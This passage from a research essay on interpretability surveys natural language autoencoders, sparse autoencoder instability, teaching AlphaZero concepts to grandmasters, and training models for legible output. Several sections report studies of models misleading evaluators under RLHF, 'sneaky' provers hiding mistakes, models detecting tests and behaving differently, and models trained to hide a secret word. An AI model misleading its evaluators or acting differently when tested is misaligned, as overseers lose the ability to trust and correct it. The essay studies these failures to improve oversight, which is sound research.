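| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods almost caught up with the ordinary one on reconstruction, but more than 99 percent of its claims remained implausible. The ordinary NLA's explanations became less truthful during training, losing nearly two thirds of their plausible claims. Someone who saw only the final FVE scores would think the two NLAs were about equally good.

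For example, one test snippet recommended doing a manual exercise after a set on a squat machine, and broke off partway through the word "exercise". The ordinary NLA's explanation described marketing for equipment for rehabilitating elderly people, and the other's described a book about exercise. Both explanations got the topic roughly right and correctly stated that the text ended in "exer", but most of their details were made up.

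The researchers offer two explanations for how false text can carry so much information. The first is that a few true fragments provide most of it, above all the description of the last token. They trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of Claude's text, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for texts about folk art and Japanese pottery for texts about burlap, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the invention. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

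The penalty may be a third reason the false claims survived, since it keeps the verbalizer close to its warm start, which in this experiment made false claims. But the remarks about Carthage disappeared despite the same penalty, so it can't be very strong. More likely, the false claims survived because true ones would not have improved reconstruction enough for training to replace them.

A follow-up supports the same conclusion. The verbalizer learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the snippet rather than describe them. After the warm start, its FVE was only 0.19, against 0.35 for an ordinary NLA at the same stage, but reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67. Its output loosely imitated the text instead of analyzing it. Given a snippet about paleo recipes, it wrote a rambling passage about paleo recipes. So at least three very different kinds of text lead to nearly the same score, and the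 warm start determines which kind the reader gets.

The experiment is limited because Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and because the researchers used 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is also much more accurate than the Qwen NLAs. Its claims about a text's theme were plausible 64 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for claims that named a person or other entity and 24 percent for claims that gave a specific detail. Its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA in the table. Larger models may well write better descriptions, but if so, the reconstruction score doesn't reflect the improvement.

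### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed level during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose. Their index, which combined false claims and writing defects, had a correlation with FVE of 0.78 to 0.96. They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that 76 to 93 percent of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it.

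Yet the descriptions were useful. A language model that read only a description could pick the true continuation out of ten options at least 96 percent of the time. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three different names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two look like misspellings of Grizzell, so they could still help a reconstructor, as we would expect under the second explanation, systematic falsehood.

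The measure is harsh in that it counts a claim as unsupported if the text doesn't back it up, even if the claim is true of the model. When the NLA for Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit before the model had written one, it apparently described a real plan. But the first line of the couplet contains no rabbit, so the most famous success of NLAs could count as a confabulation. The wrong names, however, can't be excused this way.

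Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell a true account from a false one. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account, such as that the user asks about trademark compliance, and similar false ones, such as the same account with "copyright" in place of "trademark". Another model used a description to try to rank the true account first. The score is how much better it ranked the accounts with the right description than with the wrong one, as a share of the possible improvement. A score of 0 means the right description helped no more than the wrong one, and 100 percent means perfect ranking.

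The reader scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma when given NLA descriptions, compared with between 92 and 100 percent when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen. Training rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, but it does not require them to rule out a wrong account of the same activation.

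All of those facts were in the transcript, so nobody would need an NLA to find them. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle, and checked by running the model again without the hint. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, so training on reconstruction had not brought that information into the text.

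### Whose knowledge a description contains

Even a correct description of an activation might come from the input text or from what the describing model already knows, rather than from the activation itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in two older methods. One inserts an activation into another prompt without further training, and the other is the LatentQA decoder.

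On the usual benchmarks, the describer has to answer questions from a model's activations, such as naming a country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same language model the input text instead of the activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, the same as the LatentQA decoder, which had the activations. For a second model, it did better than the decoder. A good score on these benchmarks therefore can't show that a describer has read anything from the activations beyond the input text.

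They then built a test that can't be solved from the text alone. They invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a target model on these people's biographies. The describer had never seen the biographies.

- When the attributes matched the stereotypes that go with a person's name, the LatentQA decoder got the country right 72 percent of the time.
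- When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3 percent. The describers' answers fitted the original stereotypes better than what the target had learned.
- When the names and attributes were both pure invention, both methods scored 0 percent on all six attributes.

In the reverse test, the describer had learned facts about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful describer would have had nothing to report about them, but the two methods gave the "right" answer between 12 and 50 percent of the time. These answers cannot have come from the target, so they came either from what the describer had learned or from lucky guesses.

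This is strong evidence that a fluent describer can fill gaps from its own knowledge, but weaker evidence that describers ignore what the activations contain. A probe that Li and colleagues trained on the target's activations found the attributes only 18 to 38 percent of the time, so the activations may have held little of this knowledge in a usable form. Their models also had only about 8 billion parameters, and neither method was an NLA.

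An NLA result from October 2026 points in the other direction. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models that other researchers had altered to hide a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. An NLA built for the original model has no prior information about the secret, so the word must have come from the activations. The alteration could have left an unusually clear trace, as it seems to in many specially trained models, but the result at least shows that NLA descriptions can contain information that came from neither the input nor the NLA's own training.

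### The same problem in sparse autoencoders

SAE training doesn't start from a model that already uses English, so it shows what reconstruction and sparsity select by themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that writes it back both closely matched those of its partner. The SAEs shared 42 percent of their features for a small model, but only 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

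Many of the features that appeared in only one SAE had clear and accurate labels, so they were not just noise. Another training run would have given the researchers a different and equally readable list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

More computation doesn't simply solve this. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training made the SAEs agree more, while larger dictionaries made them agree less. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. They also prove that the features will eventually agree under certain conditions, one of which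 is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. More data can bring an SAE closer to one of these solutions, but it can't make them all contain the same features.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems from the percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a typical feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Removing the features that almost never reappeared had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. Many of these features responded to superficial things like punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, the rarely reappearing features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so training finds that region consistently, but the individual features it finds there depend partly on chance.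 Similarly, two surveyors can locate every town on a flat map even if one uses north and east as axes and the other uses northeast and northwest.

That is a good defence of SAEs as descriptions of a network, but it does not solve the problem of meaning. People attach labels to the axes. If two sets of axes work equally well, the objective has not determined which concepts the explanation uses.

Readable labels don't require a trained network, as Méloux and colleagues warned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In many settings, automated descriptions of the features predicted their activity nearly as well as they did for real models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. In a control where each word got a new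 random code every time it appeared, the scores dropped to about chance.

This is probably because text itself has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves some of it. The features in the random networks tended to respond to a specific token, and they didn't become more abstract in later layers as they did in trained models. An SAE can therefore accurately describe something the network never learned. Li and colleagues found much the same with describers, whose correct answers can describe the input rather than the model.

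### Ways to tie the words to the activation

Editing a description and watching the model's behaviour can test whether the words have their ordinary meanings, which FVE can't. In an NLA with "cat" and "dog" swapped, changing "cat" to "dog" in a description would push the model towards cats. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" pushed Opus 4.6 in the intended direction about half the time. On the smaller Haiku 3.5, Fraser-Taliente's team used an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. The model then consistently wrote "mouse". The reconstructor evidently maps these words to their ordinary meanings.

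Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits show a causal connection but question what the edited state is. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model choose odd numbers more often. The researchers took this as evidence of a belief about rewards, but the edited state could also be a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards a certain output. Similarly, a state that tracks whether a prompt looks artificial would pass all of Anthropic's checks on test awareness without being a belief about being tested. The objection is right that these results don't establish a belief. But evidence that a state tracks artificiality may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model behaves differently on artificial prompts.

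Repetition is another guide to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be correct. For a text about Korean history, the NLA repeatedly named the correct dynasty, but it also named a chronicle that the text never mentions. However, the same verbalizer writes all the descriptions, so a false claim that stems from a bias in its warm start could recur as reliably as a true one.

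The reconstructor does not reliably expose individual false claims, though one might expect them to be no help in rebuilding the activation. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to check individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this by reversing single claims, and found cases where reconstruction depended on a claim's wording although its content was false. Reconstruction would probably depend on the misspelled "Grizzells" in the same way.

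Independent corroboration works best, as in Anthropic's audits. To check whether the word "vodka" had made the model treat a user as Russian, the researchers changed it to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. Such checks settle whether a particular claim is true, regardless of what the verbalizer learned from its warm start. They also rely on an investigator, who may be a person or an agent, rather than on NLA training to establish the meaning.

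A better objective could reduce the need for this. Lek and colleagues noticed that the usual reward ignores some useful information. If activations have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could describe. Suppose an activation points north, east, south or west with equal probability. The average is zero and the error is 2. A description that narrows it down to "east or west" is informative, but the average is still zero, so the verbalizer earns nothing for it.

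Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly northeast, the description "east or west" helps a lot, because the original then probably points east. On all three models, Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful as ordinary ones and contained fewer false or unsupported claims.

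| Model | Ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 8B | 81% | 73% |

This improvement came from changing only the objective, with no new human labels. But most claims still fail, and the cat and dog swap would not change the new reward either.

A more direct approach is to reward truth. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post, reports that adding a fact-checking reward made the names in descriptions more accurate while preserving the information needed for reconstruction. The check only looks for exact matches with the text, so it can't verify claims about the model's plans, which are the claims people want an NLA for. Lek and colleagues also warn that training on the source text could make descriptions less faithful to what the activation contains. A verbalizer could do well on everything people can check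 and still be wrong about the rest, like the human simulator in the diamond vault.

### A learned prior or a hand-built ontology

The evidence here supports step 3 well. Reconstruction alone gave good scores to garbled text, false text and loose imitations of the source. It did not select human concepts, and several models' descriptions became less true with more training.

Step 4, which says that people must therefore supply the concepts, gets less support. People contribute little to an NLA. They wrote a prompt of about a page, chose a length limit and set the strength of a penalty. The prompt does contain a rough ontology of things to mention, such as genre, syntax and unfinished lists. But no one listed the concepts a model might have or matched any of them to an activation. Claude supplied the words for hundreds of thousands of snippets, and it had learned to use those words from general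 training on text.

The warm start is therefore much closer to a learned prior than to the hand-written rules of the old chess programs. The prior is what the verbalizer expects a description to look like before it has learned anything from the reward. This prior originally came from people, as Rogers argues about language models in general, but interpretability researchers got it with almost no effort. Sutton argues against building in knowledge that stops a method from improving with computation, but the Carthage example suggests that training overrides this prior when it is useless.

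The prior makes it harder for the verbalizer to express concepts that people lack, because the penalty discourages new phrases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor that the model can't report. Weakening the penalty would give the verbalizer more freedom, but they expect that enough optimisation would turn the text into a code that people can't read. Someone has to decide how much readability to give up for a better reconstruction, because the reconstruction score doesn't determine the right balance.

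## Teaching people machine concepts and training machines to be understood

If people could learn a model's own concepts, it would matter less that NLA training keeps descriptions close to familiar phrases. Step 2 of the exemption argument allows for this, since its claim is that understanding requires concepts people have *or can acquire*. The best evidence on how many of these concepts people can acquire comes from chess, where researchers can teach someone an idea and then count how many new positions they get right.

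### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) recovered many human chess concepts from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, in another strong chess network. Accuracy reached 85 percent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which drive the network's better play. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

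Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. They then looked for a v made up mostly of zeros that satisfies

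v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at that step of the preferred line and a worse line. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

In an invented example, activations have two entries. The preferred line passes through (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the worse line through (1, 1) and (3, 2). The direction (0, 1) satisfies the condition because 3 is greater than 1 and 4 is greater than 2. The direction (1, 0) fails at the second step because 2 is less than 3. So whatever the second entry measures could be the reason for the plan.

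This method needs no human labels, but many of the directions it finds represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they picked a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. Students learned a concept faster when they trained on its positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But students trained on concept positions also improved more when tested on random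 positions, so the concept positions may partly have been better training material in general.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from directions typical of AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of directions typical of grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 percent of the original concepts remained. However, the test only covers what appears in games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in play.

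### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

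| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Their scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant. The number of concepts that improved is only suggestive. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and each change was equally likely to be up or down, at least 8 of the 10 scores that changed would still have gone up about 5 percent of the time.

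Only one grandmaster tried each concept, and their training had no control like the student's training on random positions. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though they point out that players at this level do so anyway. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

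In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

A chess player can follow this explanation, but it covers only one position. The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and they warn that short labels oversimplify. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. So people may be able to learn to use a machine concept before anyone can put it into words. That is enough to play better chess, but an auditor usually has to explain to others why a model is unsafe.

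In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible, and they cite the chess study as a concrete, tested example. By that standard, the grandmasters' results matter more than the missing labels. The study supports the broad reading of step 2, that people can acquire at least some machine concepts. It can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the filters had already removed nearly all of those concepts.

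### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had argued that people and models need new words for the concepts they don't share. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to make such words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding.

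Each training example asked a question, requested an answer of the new kind, and supplied a reply that showed the concept, such as a reply one sentence long. The simplest form of the training minimises the average of

−log p(reply | question, new word),

so the embedding changes until the word makes such replies likely. The researchers got better results with a version that also favours these replies over the model's usual ones. They used 2,100 examples for each of seven simple concepts.

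They measured success by how much the new word closed the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. Gemma's normal replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word cut the average to about two sentences, closing 98 percent of the gap.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the new words meant. This worked surprisingly well, even though the training had included no definitions. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model condensed the answers into a definition. The researchers checked each definition with a method they call plug-in evaluation, in which they put the definition in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the effect. They did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

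| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short replies | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Scores above 100 percent mean that the effect was stronger than in the training examples. But a definition can score well and still mislead a reader. The definition for "wrong answers" was to use random words, misspellings and incomplete sentences. Following it produces wrong answers, but someone reading it would think the word meant gibberish.

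Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that stood for single-sentence replies, which makes little sense to an English speaker. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a language model in place of a human reader. A model might score "lack" as a good description even though a person would learn nothing from it. Adding a second model as a check would not necessarily help, because "lack" worked on both Gemma and Gemini. Denamganaï found that descriptions from some NLAs work on a reader from another model family. That is good evidence against a private code between two networks, but it doesn't fully establish that the words mean what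 people think they mean.

Most of these new words also stood for concepts that people already had. The closest thing to a machine concept was a word for replies to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference reply. Gemma produced such replies 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent with five examples in the prompt. The word gave useful control over a property that would be hard to describe, but nobody tested whether people understood the property any better.

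Kim, who worked on both the AlphaZero study and neologism learning, proposed with colleagues in 2025 that a model should actively teach people about itself. It would talk with the user, infer what they already know and adapt its explanations. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest letting chess players try a move and see how AlphaZero would reply. This would probably have helped the grandmasters, who could study AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask why their own ideas failed.

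This kind of teaching depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that it is less suitable for high-stakes cases where a model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the result depends on the person as well as the model.

### Training for answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to produce output that people find easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

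To prevent this, the researchers trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether they are correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that are incorrect and convince it.

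The next verifier trains on both new and earlier solutions, so it learns to detect mistakes that the previous verifier missed. If a sneaky solution hides a mistake in a long calculation, for example, the verifier can learn to give long calculations lower scores. The helpful prover then scores higher by writing the steps out clearly.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and people became better and faster at checking its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. But it remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated the tax, because one model could solve the problem without having to make its solution readable, and another could turn that solution into a readable proof.

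The sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for both people and the verifier to check. This suggests that a small model can share a human checker's strengths and weaknesses, but the finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The known answers seem essential. In another version, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no roles and no reward for being correct. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This evidence is weak because it comes from another flawed pilot, but it is what we would expect if rewarding a prover for being convincing does not by itself make its solutions clearer.

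A solution that people can check is also different from an explanation of the model. The model might reach its answer by one method and then write a textbook proof, which would show that the answer was right but not how the model found it. Applying the game to interpretability would require known answers about how the model works internally, which researchers rarely have.

### Training on human approval

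If nobody knows the right explanation, developers could ask people which one they find best and train the model on their answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can teach models to mislead people.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the story. In the other task, the model wrote programs, which evaluators could run and test for ten minutes. Training made evaluators approve the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often but barely made it more correct. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers.

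| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their made-up evidence more believable. Its faulty programs became harder to read but still passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

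A later check of the code weakens these findings considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models for the story task were never given the story, so they could not have rewarded the model in training for being right. That model was given so little of the story that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from it, so it could not learn to be right.

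Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the exploitation did not return. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but it may not be the only cause of the original result. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

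The flawed version may be the better guide to interpretability, because people who rate explanations of an activation can't compare them with what the network computed, much as the reward model had to judge answers without seeing the story. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answers were correct. These models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often.

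### Rewarding correct predictions

People can test some explanations of a model by using them to predict its behavior. If the explanation is that a model refuses requests because it detects legal risk, a reader can predict which new requests it will refuse, then run the model to check. Steinhardt's proposal for *scalable end to end interpretability* includes a reward based on how well people perform with an assistant's help, and uses a language model in place of the person.

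One simple way to write such a reward is

log₂ q(y | x, z) − log₂ q(y | x),

where x is a new input, y is what the model actually did, z is the explanation, and q is the probability that the reader gave to y. The second term is the reader's prediction without the explanation, so an explanation earns nothing for what the reader could already guess.

Suppose a reader thinks a model is 50 percent likely to refuse a request, and it does refuse. An explanation that had raised the reader's estimate to 80 percent would score log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. A false explanation that had lowered the estimate to 20 percent would score about −1.32 bits. A more persuasive one would score even lower, because the reader would be more confident in the wrong prediction. If the reward were the reader's approval instead, the same false explanation could score highly.

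The AlphaZero study used this kind of test to select concepts and measure learning, but not as a reward for writing explanations. Schut and colleagues scored the student network, and later the grandmasters, by how often they chose AlphaZero's move in positions they had not studied. The score did not depend on whether anyone found AlphaZero's lines convincing, so a grandmaster who admired an idea but misunderstood it would still have got the next puzzle wrong.

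Prediction can still be a poor measure of understanding. The explanation "This model refuses questions about weapons" might predict refusals well whether the model is responding to legal risk or to danger to the user. To separate these causes, the reader could also predict what happens when researchers suppress the model's representation of legal risk. This test would favour an explanation of the mechanism over a summary of behaviour.

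No score based on prediction can cover cases that researchers never test. In the diamond vault example, an explanation could predict the system's behaviour perfectly until someone covered the camera with a convincing picture. A model that can detect tests creates the same problem, because it may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

Such a reward favours understanding when explanations are scored by how well they help a reader predict the model's actual behaviour on new cases. It favours persuasion if readers rate the explanations directly, or if the "correct" behaviour is only another person's opinion of what the model probably did. If the reader is a language model, the reward could also favour words like "lack", which improve a machine's predictions without helping people. Having people make predictions from some of the explanations would reveal this.

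### How far human feedback can stretch

Human feedback is expensive compared with computation, but a leading AI company could afford a million ordinary judgements. At three minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. At the rates Wen and colleagues paid for the story task, $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, they would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million.

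Using a model as a stand-in for human judges reduces the number of judgements people have to make. Kirchner and colleagues trained against a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover, and people still found the solutions easier to check. But training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the solutions were correct but hard to follow when it was as large as the prover. People may therefore be most useful for choosing a stand-in and checking that it still resembles them as training continues.

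Expert learners are much harder to replace. The four grandmasters attempted only 103 scored puzzles between them, and few other people could have taken their place. More computation could find more concepts in AlphaZero and select better examples, but it would not produce more world champions to learn from them. Only a handful of people may be able to learn a concept at the limit of human ability, and their time limits how much can be taught.

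Even with good teaching, people can learn only so many concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles to study three or four concepts, while one SAE dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million entries. Many of those entries have familiar meanings that don't need to be taught, but people could not study all the unfamiliar ones. Someone will have to decide which concepts are worth teaching, and an automated system may have to do much of the sorting before people see them.
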